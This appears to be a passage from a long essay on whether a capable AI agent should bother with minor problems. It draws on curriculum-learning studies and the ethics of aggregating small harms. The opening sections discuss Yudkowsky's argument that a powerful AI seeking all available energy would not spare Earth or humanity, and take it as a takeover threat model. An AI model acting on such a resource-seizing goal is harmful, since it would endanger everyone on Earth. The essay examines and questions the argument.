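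Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had bought three billion things, and there are far more things to buy than that. Even for a kind agent, a problem isn't worth solving just because it is cheap to solve, since the same money could go to any of billions of other cheap problems.

The argument also assumes that some AI will want all the energy it can get, and Yudkowsky expects companies to build one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. This forecast about companies and how they train AI is much less certain than the arithmetic.

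Readers discussing the essay online pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Billions of other people could also ask him for the same amount, which gives him a reason to refuse a stranger. The AI wouldn't have that reason, because there is only one Earth. Others replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that an AI with a little generosity might spend it on something other than us. But humanity already exists and would have built the AI, which distinguishes it from the countless other possible causes.

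An AI that cared about us a little might still not care enough to spare Earth. It would have to give up Earth's raw materials as well as the sunlight, and one reader noted that heat from the collectors could overheat the planet even with a gap for sunlight. The AI might therefore have to give up much more than 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Most of these replies are about whether an AI would care about us and how much, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate question. He claims only that we can't answer it from the size of the Solar System.

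### Why trade may not protect the weaker side

Perhaps people could pay the AI for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Comparative advantage means that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is faster at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trading cuts the faster country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the slower one's from 50 to 45. These gains are relative to being left alone, so, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, the weaker side must own itself and be free to refuse. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to produce what it was relatively good at, but how well the Portuguese lived would be up to him.

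The weaker side also has to keep whatever it needs to live. In the example with large and small problems, suppose the agent could do a tenth more work if it had the people's land and energy. It could then solve 100 extra small problems a day, compared with the 50 the people solve, so an agent that cared only about the number of problems solved would take the land. Something similar happened to horses when their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon reports that the world has 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe 90 per cent fewer.

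Dillon doesn't deny that comparative advantage would still apply to people and advanced AI, but he argues that it determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. If AI labour is cheap and easy to expand, wages could fall below what people need to live on.

In *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect people to fare better against AI than horses did against engines. People can use new technology to become more productive, they aren't perfect substitutes for AI the way horses were for engines, and they own the AI, so they will spend some of the gains on things other people make. Ownership seems the most important reason, but it protects people through property rights rather than comparative advantage, and it does little for anyone who owns nothing.

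### Indifferent and benevolent agents

These arguments mostly predict what an indifferent agent would do, not what a benevolent one should do. An indifferent agent would solve our problems, large or small, only if doing so helped it get something else. Comparative advantage may give it a reason to use our labour, but that doesn't mean it would care how we live.

A benevolent agent values what people would gain from its help, so it has a strong reason to help when doing so takes little. Keeping everyone on Earth alive would be well worth 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its income. Plato's claim that those who are able to help have no excuse for neglect is about agents of this kind, since he assumes that the gods are good. The sunlight argument therefore gives a benevolent agent no reason to leave minor problems alone.

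Such an agent could still leave small problems to people, because people give up less than it would by solving them. But it should make sure they have the time, money and tools to do so, just as a hospital that leaves filing to clerks so that its surgeons can operate needs to employ clerks.

### Help that makes effort pointless

A benevolent agent with plenty of time could still do harm by solving people's problems for them. *Free to Optimize* (2009), one of Yudkowsky's "Fun Theory" essays on what would make a future worth living in, describes two ways this can happen. Help can be so strong that what happens to people no longer depends on their choices. People may also stop trying if they believe help will always come. Some children who inherit a hundred million dollars, for example, never have much reason to become good at anything.

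Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to your total. This is true even though the AI's interference looks very small, since you earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. If an AI instead gave you $1 million whatever you did, your work would still make you $999,750 richer.

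| What the AI does | You work | You do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1 million regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

If you work, the second AI gives you 4,000 times as much as the first, yet it interferes less with your life because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. On this view, it matters whether your own efforts change the result, not how much help you get.

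The best help Yudkowsky can think of is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough that people can use them to plan their own lives. Everyone knows that gravity makes no exceptions, so rather than pray for one, engineers learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems are too complicated for people to plan around in this way, since no one person can know all the regulations.

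The autonomy argument supports correcting the form. A form that people can understand gives them more control over what happens to them, and the agent can provide it without managing anyone's life. The argument counts against following people around to undo their mistakes, but the agent can still make the world easier to use.

### What would be left to do?

Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "post-instrumental" world where machines do almost everything better than people. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that machines would also outdo people's efforts to improve themselves. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep, and an AI could edit your brain so that you knew a subject without studying. It is hard to see how people in such a world could have a purpose, if that means putting sustained effort into something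 worthwhile.

But in *The path to utopia*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that getting rid of everything bad in life might be reason enough to want a world where machines solve our problems. People could still choose artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but using a club is part of the goal. People could also take on tasks because someone else wants them to do the work themselves. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write an excellent one, but the couple could still be disappointed that their friend hadn't made the effort.

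If golf and wedding speeches can give people a purpose, nobody has to leave faulty forms unfixed to provide one. Some people will find this unsatisfying because they want their effort to make the world better. Hammerton notes that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considers making the world better a crucial part of a meaningful life. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom doesn't fully defend this reply, or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against everything else a utopia would offer. Having real problems to solve may therefore have some value, but nobody has shown how much.

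### Who wants to keep the problem?

People who suffer from a minor problem may not want an agent to leave it unsolved for their benefit. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* argues that a good future leaves people with real decisions and room for mistakes, but ends senseless death. One commenter distinguishes problems people tackle because they want the solution from problems they tackle for fun. Cancer researchers may find their work inspiring, but the commenter thinks no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended cancer. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for cancer, saying he wouldn't care who cured it.

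Minor problems divide in the same way. Someone doing a crossword would be annoyed if an agent filled in the answers. But a person stuck on a faulty form just wants to finish it, and is unlikely to be grateful if the agent leaves them to struggle for their own good.

The person who enjoys solving a problem may not be the one who suffers from it. A village mechanic might love repairing an old water pump, but if the agent leaves the pump alone for his sake, his neighbours will have to carry buckets from the river every time it breaks.

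The commenter also suspects that problems are more absorbing when the solution matters, in which case games might be a poor substitute for real work. But the more a solution matters, the more people suffer waiting for it. An agent therefore has little reason to leave a serious problem unsolved to give someone else the satisfaction of solving it.

One way to respect people's wishes is to offer help and let them refuse it. This works for a leaking tap, but less well for a public form, because one correction affects everybody who uses it. Somebody needs the authority to choose for all of them. An offer may also weaken people's effort even if they never accept it, though not always. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that people can already hire a helicopter to take them up Everest, but climbers still want to go up on foot.

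With a minor problem, the agent can usually wait until someone asks for help. If a woman wants to mend her own bicycle and gives up after an hour, the agent can mend it then, and she has lost only an hour. Some climbers, though, might feel that a climb doesn't count unless they could really die. Bostrom briefly suggests places where no rescue is available. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse there, regrets the choice and shouts for help. If the agent ignores the shout, it lets the climber die, but if it always answers, it removes the danger the climber came for.

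## Begin with small problems in order to learn

Working on a problem can make an agent better at the next one, so a small problem may be worth taking up even if its solution has almost no value. The puzzle in the table is worth 1 unit, but solving it halves the work needed on the disease.

### The four problems with the puzzle first

An agent that ranks the four problems by value per hour works on the form, then the disease, then the puzzle, for a total of 5,021 units. It learns nothing new from the puzzle, because by then it has already spent 2,000 hours on the disease.

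If the agent starts with the puzzle, the disease takes only 1,000 hours. The whole list then takes 1 + 2 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,003 hours, exactly the time the agent has, and yields 1 + 20 + 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,021 units. If the agent never solved the puzzle, it would get 5,020. The hour spent on the puzzle therefore adds 1,001 units, 1 from the puzzle itself and 1,000 from the work on the catastrophe, which the agent now has time to do.

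The agent still has to work on the catastrophe before the disease because of the deadline at hour 1,500, even though work on the disease now yields five times as much per hour.

| Hour when each job ends | Disease before catastrophe | Catastrophe before disease |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 1 | 1 |
| Form | 3 | 3 |
| Disease | 1,003 | 2,003 |
| Catastrophe | 2,003 (too late) | 1,003 |
| Total value | 5,021 | 6,021 |

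The gain also depends on how much time the lesson saves. If the puzzle saved 900 hours of work on the disease instead of 1,000, there wouldn't be enough time left for the catastrophe, and the total would still be 5,021.

The puzzle can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to help. Suppose it takes three hours, which leaves no time for the form, and the agent can tell at once whether it has learnt anything useful. The agent finishes with 6,001 units if it has and 5,001 if it hasn't. Skipping the puzzle gives 5,020, so the puzzle is worth trying if it has more than a 1.9 per cent chance of helping.

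### When is information worth having?

The puzzle makes later work faster. A small problem can also help by showing the agent which large problem to choose. The value of information is how much better later choices become because of what the agent learns now:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now.

Suppose the catastrophe's 1,000 expected units come from a 10 per cent chance that the work is worth 10,000 units and a 90 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. There is no puzzle, but the agent can use its spare hour for a small trial that reveals which is true. Without the trial, it would choose the disease, worth 5,000. With the trial, it chooses the catastrophe one time in ten and the disease otherwise, which gives

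0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 5,500.

The trial is therefore worth 500 units, even though it solves nothing. But if the work on the catastrophe could be worth at most 4,000 units, the trial would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose the disease whatever the result.

An unreliable trial can also be worth nothing. Suppose this one is right only 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, it gives a favourable result in 26, and the work is valuable in only 8 of those. A favourable result would raise the expected value of the work to about 3,100 units, which isn't enough to change the agent's choice. The trial has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to have any value, and at 95 per cent it is worth 250 units. An agent that takes on a small job to learn about a large one should therefore ask whether any likely result would change its plans.

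### Pólya, Feynman and Hamming

In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician Polya advises readers who can't solve a problem to try a related one first, perhaps one that is easier or keeps only part of the original condition. For example, someone who wants the longest diagonal of a box measuring 3 by 4 by 12 could start with the diagonal of its 3 by 4 base, which is 5 by Pythagoras' theorem. Applying the theorem again, to sides of 5 and 12, gives 13. The easier problem provides both a number and a method for solving the original, and Polya recommends looking for both.

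Polya recommends easier problems only to readers who are stuck on a hard one, and the easier problem should resemble it. In *Solve An Easier Related Problem*, Jackson (2026) warns teachers that students may invent a problem that has nothing to do with the original. Polya also tells readers to ask afterwards whether they can use the result or the method for some other problem. An agent that goes straight on to its next job may miss what the easier problem could teach it.

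The physicist Richard Feynman defended small problems for a different reason. In 1966 his former student Koichi Mano wrote to him that he was working on a "humble" problem about how electromagnetic waves travel through a turbulent atmosphere. Feynman replied, in a letter reproduced in Farnam Street's *Richard Feynman’s Letter on What Problems to Solve*, that worthwhile problems are those you can really solve or help to solve. He advised Mano to take even simpler problems until he found some he could solve easily. Feynman listed humble problems of his own, such as getting electroplated metal to stick to plastic radio knobs. He had failed to solve some of them, including friction on polished surfaces and, after several years of work, turbulence.

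Feynman's reasons were mainly the pleasure of success and the good of helping other people, even if only by answering a colleague's question. These may be good reasons, but they don't depend on the small problem leading to a larger one. His test is also much less useful to a highly capable agent than to Mano, because it rules out problems you can't do anything about, and such an agent may face very few of those.

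Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, was much less patient with small problems. In a talk that Cal Newport's *You and Your Research* summarises, he argued that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, and that the average scientist plays it safe. But he counted a problem as important only if solving it would have a clear impact and the scientist had a "reasonable attack" on it. Travelling faster than light would change the world, but it wasn't an important problem to Hamming because nobody knows how to begin.

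Hamming therefore agrees with Feynman that you need a way to make progress, but he also wants the result to matter. His definition allows some small problems, because solving one might provide the missing attack on a large one. He estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 great problems in mind. Someone with such a list can judge a small problem by whether it might help with one of the great ones.

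### How learning agents choose what to practise

People who train AI systems face a similar choice, because a system that practises only hard tasks may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. One solution is to choose tasks by learning progress, the rate at which the system is getting better at each task. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal g as

LP(g) = P(g, t + k) − P(g, t),

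where P is the probability of success, t is the number of attempts so far, and k is the number of further attempts. Nobody can observe future improvement, so they follow the usual practice of substituting recent improvement, P(g, t) − P(g, t − k). They also ignore the sign, so that a skill the system is losing gets more practice too.

| Task | Success rate before | Success rate now | Absolute progress |
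|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Getting worse | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A system that practises in proportion to these invented numbers would spend 60 per cent of its time on the task it is getting better at, 40 per cent on the one it is getting worse at, and none on the others. If it chose by reward, it would keep repeating the mastered task. If it chose tasks of medium difficulty, it might guess coin tosses forever. People seem to use a similar signal. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who could choose their own learning activities tracked their progress and used it to decide what to do.

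Learning progress does not distinguish a task the system is just about to learn from an impossible one, since the system's record on both is zero. Systems that use this measure therefore also try some tasks at random. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring how well a system does after it has had time to adapt to a task, which might show some improvements that its first attempts don't.

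Gaven and colleagues tested their method, MAGELLAN, in a text game where a language model picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Of the game's 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants in its food chain. Only about 25 goals involved carnivores. The model had 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal, which is very few for estimating progress on each goal separately. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the model to predict success from a goal's wording, so an attempt at one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones.

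The researchers compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, tracking every goal separately, and tracking groups of goals that experts had defined. Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 per cent success on every type of goal. The method with expert groups learnt faster because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the system could easily avoid.

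The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use learning progress to find a few useful tasks among thousands of useless ones. But the model was tiny, with 248 million parameters, and the game was built for the test. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world learning.

### Practising one thing to get better at another

Learning progress wouldn't tell an agent to solve the puzzle in order to cure the disease, because it measures improvement only on the task the agent practises. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out what it leaves out. In their analysis, the value of practising a task is

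progress on that task
+ immediate progress on other tasks
+ the progress that later practice then brings,

with each task's progress weighted by how much the task matters. Nearly all the puzzle's value is in the last line, because nothing else improves until the agent starts work on the disease.

They tested the idea in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting, with 256 goals. The player was a program that learnt by trial and error. Before it started, a separate language model read descriptions of the goals and judged which ones would help with which others, and what the player should be able to do before attempting each one. The player then practised goals at which it was improving and that seemed likely to help with a chosen target.

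For comparison, one player used learning progress without the language model's advice. Since only the target counted, this player tracked its progress on the target and chose among the other goals at random. Another player practised only the target.

| Target | With the model's advice | Learning progress only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Collect 64 wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
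| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |

These are average success rates over five runs, after about 1.5 billion steps in the game. Individual runs varied a lot. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the advice helped the player learn faster but made little difference by the end.

The players that practised only the target failed because the game rewarded them only for reaching it, so they had no partial success to build on. With the advice, a player could practise collecting smaller amounts of wood first and move on to 64 once it could do that reliably, which is close to what Polya recommends.

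The advice helped less when all 256 goals mattered equally. A player that could use skills learnt on one goal as steps towards another reached an average success rate of 31.3 per cent with the advice and 25.5 per cent without it. For a player that couldn't reuse skills, the advice made almost no difference by the end of training. So the case for starting small seems strongest when the agent has a particular hard goal and can build directly on what it has learnt.

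### Do the lessons carry over?

Skills learned on easy problems often carry over to a hard problem when it is a longer or more complicated version of the easy ones. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two language models in five simulated environments. In one of them, a shopping website, training only on easy tasks raised the larger model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent.

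But training it directly on the hard tasks raised the score to 81.4 per cent. Practising hard tasks was the better preparation for them in all five environments for the larger model and in three for the smaller one. Xi and colleagues say that training on easy tasks and then hard ones is best in most cases, but that order had the highest overall score in only five of their ten comparisons. These models already succeeded at some of the hard tasks before training, so they could learn from practising them directly, unlike the Craftax players that never reached their target.

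Training helped much less in environments other than the one a model had trained in. Average scores in those other environments changed by −3.2 to +6.7 percentage points, depending on the training environment. Training the larger model to move around a simple grid world reduced its shopping score from about 29 per cent to about 10 per cent.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that practising simple problems helps models solve more complex ones in the same format, but barely helps or worsens performance when the format changes.

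Practice can also help less when it is much easier or harder than the eventual task. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted questions from six sets into ten levels of difficulty and trained seven models on one level at a time. The models usually improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models did worse than they had with no training. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) finds that practice on easy maths problems helps with moderately harder ones, but the gains level off as the problems become more complex.

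An agent might therefore need a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that not every hard problem has a natural series leading up to it, and that adding loosely related problems does not always help.

People may also struggle to choose the right small problems for an AI system. Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of problems from the results of thousands of language models and found that it was usually only weakly related to human measures such as school grade. A problem that a teacher considers an easy place to start could be one of the hardest for the model.

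### When easy work displaces hard work

An agent that is allowed to start small may never start on a large problem, because it can always find another small one that might teach it something. Similarly, someone who has to write a difficult report can spend the morning answering emails and feel productive.

Something similar can happen in training. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a language model on 256 maths problems that it almost never solved, with and without 256 easier ones. With the easier problems added, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first. But progress soon stalled, and it ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. The training method reinforces successful attempts, and most of those were on problems the model could already solve.

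A second experiment used just one easy problem and one hard one. Also practising an unrelated easy problem slowed the model's progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slowed it less, but the model still took much longer than when it practised only the hard problem. It learnt fastest when the researchers gave it the beginning of a human-written solution to the hard problem. So if a hint is available, an agent may do better to use it than to practise on an easier problem.

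These results seem to conflict with the Craftax ones, where players succeeded only with easier goals. The most likely explanation is that the Craftax players practised steps towards the target and moved on once they had learnt them. The easy maths problems weren't steps towards the hard ones, and they stayed in the mix throughout.

Before starting a small problem in order to learn, the agent should say which large problem it is supposed to help with, and limit the hours it will spend finding out whether it does. Learning progress alone isn't enough, because someone can keep getting faster at answering emails for months without getting any better at writing reports.

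### What is left for a very capable agent to learn?

Speed alone doesn't make small problems less instructive. An agent a hundred times faster would solve the puzzle in 36 seconds and save 10 hours on the disease, the same proportion as before. But it would have time for the whole list anyway, so solving the puzzle would only help it get the other results sooner.

The agent's existing knowledge matters more, because solving the puzzle saves nothing if the agent already knows the method it teaches. An agent that has mastered nearly every small problem will make almost no progress on them. Gaven and colleagues created a similar situation by replacing all the goals after their model had mastered the simpler types. MAGELLAN's estimates then showed no progress on any goal, so it had no basis for preferring one to another.

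Even a brilliant agent can learn things from small problems that it can't work out by thinking, such as how people will misread a question on a form. It could try a new version of the form on a thousand people before giving it to a million, so that a mistake would waste a thousandth as much time. What it learns from the trial might also help it write other forms.

A clean record on 300 forms would be much weaker evidence that the agent can be trusted with the catastrophe. Even an agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of jobs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without one. And a clean record on forms doesn't show how the agent would handle a problem where it faces different pressures and has more power to do harm.

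### Checking that a lesson has transferred

Evidence that practice on small problems transfers to a large one has to come from the agent's performance on the large one. The agent has to do better than if it had spent the same hours on the large problem directly. It should also do better than after the same amount of practice on unrelated small problems, since any practice might help a little.

Pappalardo and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by shuffling the goals in the language model's map of which ones help with which. The shuffled map still brought some of the benefit, but in the runs where the player reached the dungeon or placed a furnace, it happened to favour a goal the player needed, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. That makes it more plausible that the right small goals helped, and not just extra variety.

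An agent with one disease to cure can't repeat the experiment, but it can estimate in advance how long each stage should take. Suppose the first stage should take 100 hours without the puzzle's lesson and 50 with it, and the agent can pause work on the disease without losing anything. The agent does the puzzle and the form, then completes that stage before deciding what to do next. If the stage takes 50 hours, the agent switches to the catastrophe, finishes it by hour 1,053, and has exactly enough time left to cure the disease, for all 6,021 units. If the stage takes 100 hours, the lesson hasn't helped, so the agent gives up on the catastrophe and finishes the disease at hour 2,003, for 5,021 units.

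If the agent had gone straight to the catastrophe and only then discovered that the disease still needed 2,000 hours, it would have finished with just 1,021. Without the check, that order is the better choice only if the agent is more than 80 per cent sure that the lesson will transfer.

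## Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one

All five answers depend on how an agent weighs a small harm to many people against a large harm to a few. The form's value of 20 units in the table of four problems already assumes one way of doing this, because it is the sum of a million tiny benefits. Many philosophers think an agent shouldn't add up such benefits when somebody's life is at stake.

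Suppose the agent can either correct the form or save a child who would otherwise die sixty years early. Ten minutes each for a million people comes to about 19 years. If an hour of paperwork were as bad as an hour of lost life, the agent should save the child if the form had a million users, but correct the form if it had more than about 3.2 million. An hour of paperwork is obviously less bad than an hour of lost life, but even if it is only a hundredth as bad, 320 million users would be enough to justify correcting the form. An agent whose work reaches billions of people would often face such choices. If small harms add up without limit, it can't dismiss minor problems, but if they don't, it should save the child however many people use the form.

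Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, uses two choices to distinguish the main positions. In each, you can save one person from death or a larger number of people from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first choice and a mild headache in the second. Someone who accepts full aggregation saves the larger group in both cases if it is large enough, while someone who refuses to aggregate saves the one person in both. Limited aggregation is the view that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of mild headaches can.

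### From one death to ten billion headaches

The best-known argument for full aggregation is in Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997). A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. Likewise, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. If every harm short of death can be outweighed by enough milder harms, and enough mutilations are worse than one death, then a chain of these comparisons implies that enough mild headaches are worse than one death. In Norcross's short version, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, so ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death.

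The philosopher Dale Dorsey, whose version Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, examines, breaks the argument into four premises:

- Badness: a headache is bad.
- Aggregation: harms to different people can be added up.
- Continuity: for every harm there is a lesser one, enough of which would outweigh it.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is worse than another, it is also worse than anything the other is worse than.

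Supporters of full aggregation accept all four premises. Dorsey rejects continuity, and the philosopher Larry Temkin questions transitivity. Those who refuse to aggregate reject the second premise altogether, while supporters of limited aggregation reject it only when one harm is much smaller than the other.

John Broome pointed out that continuity as stated isn't quite strong enough. A series of harms with badness 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on gets worse forever without reaching 1, so a death with badness 1 might lie beyond the whole series. The argument needs a chain with a finite number of steps. Dorsey's chain starts with death, moves to migraines seven days a week, then six, and so on down to one barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute.

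Anyone who rejects continuity has to say where this chain breaks. If it breaks at death, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Dorsey puts the break where a harm starts to interfere with someone's major life plans. Schönherr replies with the example of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but gets headaches from the noise and settles for the flute, his second choice. On Dorsey's view, Bob's loss is worse than everybody else having headaches almost bad enough to disrupt their own plans. Schönherr thinks it plainly isn't, and any other break would face a similar comparison between harms on either side of it.

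An agent that rejects transitivity can keep all the individual comparisons, but it can be left with no acceptable choice. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

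Norcross also argues that most of us already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government must impose one. He considers several ways this case might differ from the headaches. For example, drivers choose to take the risk, but he replies that children and people who breathe the extra pollution don't. However, slower roads may take a lot of time from each driver, which weakens the comparison. Ten minutes a day, 250 days a year for forty years, comes to nearly 1,700 hours. Losing that much time is not a minor harm, so someone can accept fast roads and still deny that headaches can outweigh a life.

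The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't explain why people resist the conclusion either. Norcross describes a man who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches and hurrying to catch a train when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he stops, he will miss the train and the headaches will go uncured. Most people think he should stop, however many headaches he could have cured, even though he wouldn't be killing the baby by walking on.

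### Dust specks

Yudkowsky's *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) asks whether you would prefer that one person be tortured for fifty years, or that 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye, which they barely notice before blinking it away. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below it, more than 7 trillion layers high. Yudkowsky called the answer obvious without saying which he meant, but he accepts the torture as the lesser evil.

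A reader's reply, *How bad is the torture option?*, tries to estimate how many specks would be as bad as the torture. The reader supposes that a brain has ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a moment with a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the reader counts 1.5 billion, apparently forgetting to multiply by ten), so the torture is as bad as roughly 8 million billion specks, or a million for each person now alive. The figures are guesses, but any plausible figures would give a total far below 3^^^3.

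A chain of comparisons like Norcross's removes the need to guess. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) starts with one person in water at 200 degrees. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 to be in water at 199.98. If each step remains worse than the last until the water is merely uncomfortable, then a vast number of people in uncomfortable water is worse than one person being boiled.

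Getting from 200 degrees to 100 takes 10,000 steps, and multiplying the number of victims by 100 at each step gives a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros. Far fewer might be enough, since the blogger chose a large multiplier to make each step convincing. But the argument shows only that some number of small harms outweighs the large one, and that number may be greater than the population of the Earth, so an agent could accept the argument and still put grave problems first in every choice it faces.

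Readers discussing Yudkowsky's puzzle found an argument that doesn't need the chain. Suppose four people have pain levels of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Adding one unit to each of the last three gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. Giving all three units to the first person instead gives 3, 0, 1 and 2, which are the same levels assigned to different people. If it doesn't matter who is at which level, three small harms are exactly as bad as one large one. The same argument works for a trillion people spread over a trillion levels.

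One reader objected that the original puzzle doesn't start people at different levels of pain. If everyone starts at 0, the specks leave them all at 1, a level the reader hardly cares about. That is a fair objection to the puzzle, but an agent that affects billions of people will affect some who are already in severe pain. A small extra harm may matter much more to them, so the agent shouldn't assume that a problem is minor for everyone because it is minor for most people.

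### Refusing to add

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people saved doesn't matter. If a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, he would toss a coin. His reason was that no one would lose more than his own life, even if all five died.

Taurek also compared a stranger's life with somebody's arm. His argument, as Parfit summarises it in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), is that if Y may save his own arm rather than X's life, it can't be true that we ought to save X's life rather than Y's arm. Taurek rejects the natural reply that Y would lose an arm by saving X, while we would lose nothing.

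On his view, an agent would have no duty to work on a problem just because it is widespread. But the view goes too far, because it would also let the agent toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving a billion. Few philosophers accept this, even among those who reject adding up minor harms such as headaches.

T. M. Scanlon's 1998 example of the transmitter room supports a narrower refusal to add up harms. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks. We can take the match off the air for fifteen minutes to rescue him, or leave him there until it ends in an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million, because no viewer has nearly as much at stake as he does. But Scanlon does let numbers count when the smaller harm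 is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

### How close is close enough?

Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule in 2014. Each person has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agent should satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest combined strength.

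Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is strong enough to count against a larger one by asking what people may do for themselves. You may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, so a claim to keep one's legs is relevant to a claim to life. But you may not let a stranger die to cure your own headache, so you can't complain if somebody else refuses to do it for you. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, adds that the same is true of everyone else with a headache, so none of their claims should count against the life.

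Schönherr doubts that this test shows what a third party should do. A man may favour his own arm because it is his, but an agent deciding whom to help has no such personal stake. If the man's special concern for himself is what makes his claim relevant, it is unclear why the agent should share that concern.

Tomlin's main objection concerns groups of people with different problems. Suppose, with invented weights, that a death counts for 95, a severe impairment for 10 and a mild one for 1, and that mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. Group A is one dying person and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment. The agent should save B, by 100 to 95. Suppose ten people facing mild impairment then join each group. Those in A raise its total to 105 because they compete with severe impairments, but B stays at 100 because its new members compete with a death. The agent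 should now save A, although both groups gained identical members.

If the agent instead compares every claim with the strongest one in either group, a group can lose priority because a dying person joins it. Suppose Group A is 200 people facing mild impairment and Group B is the same ten people facing severe impairment. The agent should save A, by 200 to 100. If a dying person then joins A, the 200 mild impairments stop counting because they are too minor compared with death. A drops to 95, and the agent should save B.

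In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer tries to repair the view by balancing claims against each other, starting with the strongest. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto a whole type of much weaker claim if counting claims of that type would stop her from being saved. So in the first example, mild impairments count on both sides or on neither, and B wins either way. In the second, the dying person has no reason to veto claims that help her, so A wins.

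This deals with Tomlin's two cases, but an agent with a long list of problems faces another, which Liao and Lim (2024) adapt from Norcross in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. The agent can save one life, spare a thousand people severe impairment, or spare a million people mild impairment. While the life can be saved, the mild impairments may not count, so the agent sets out to help the thousand. If saving the life then becomes impossible, the mild impairments do count, and the agent should switch to helping the million. Its ranking of the two groups therefore depends on whether it could save the life, which it had already decided not to do.

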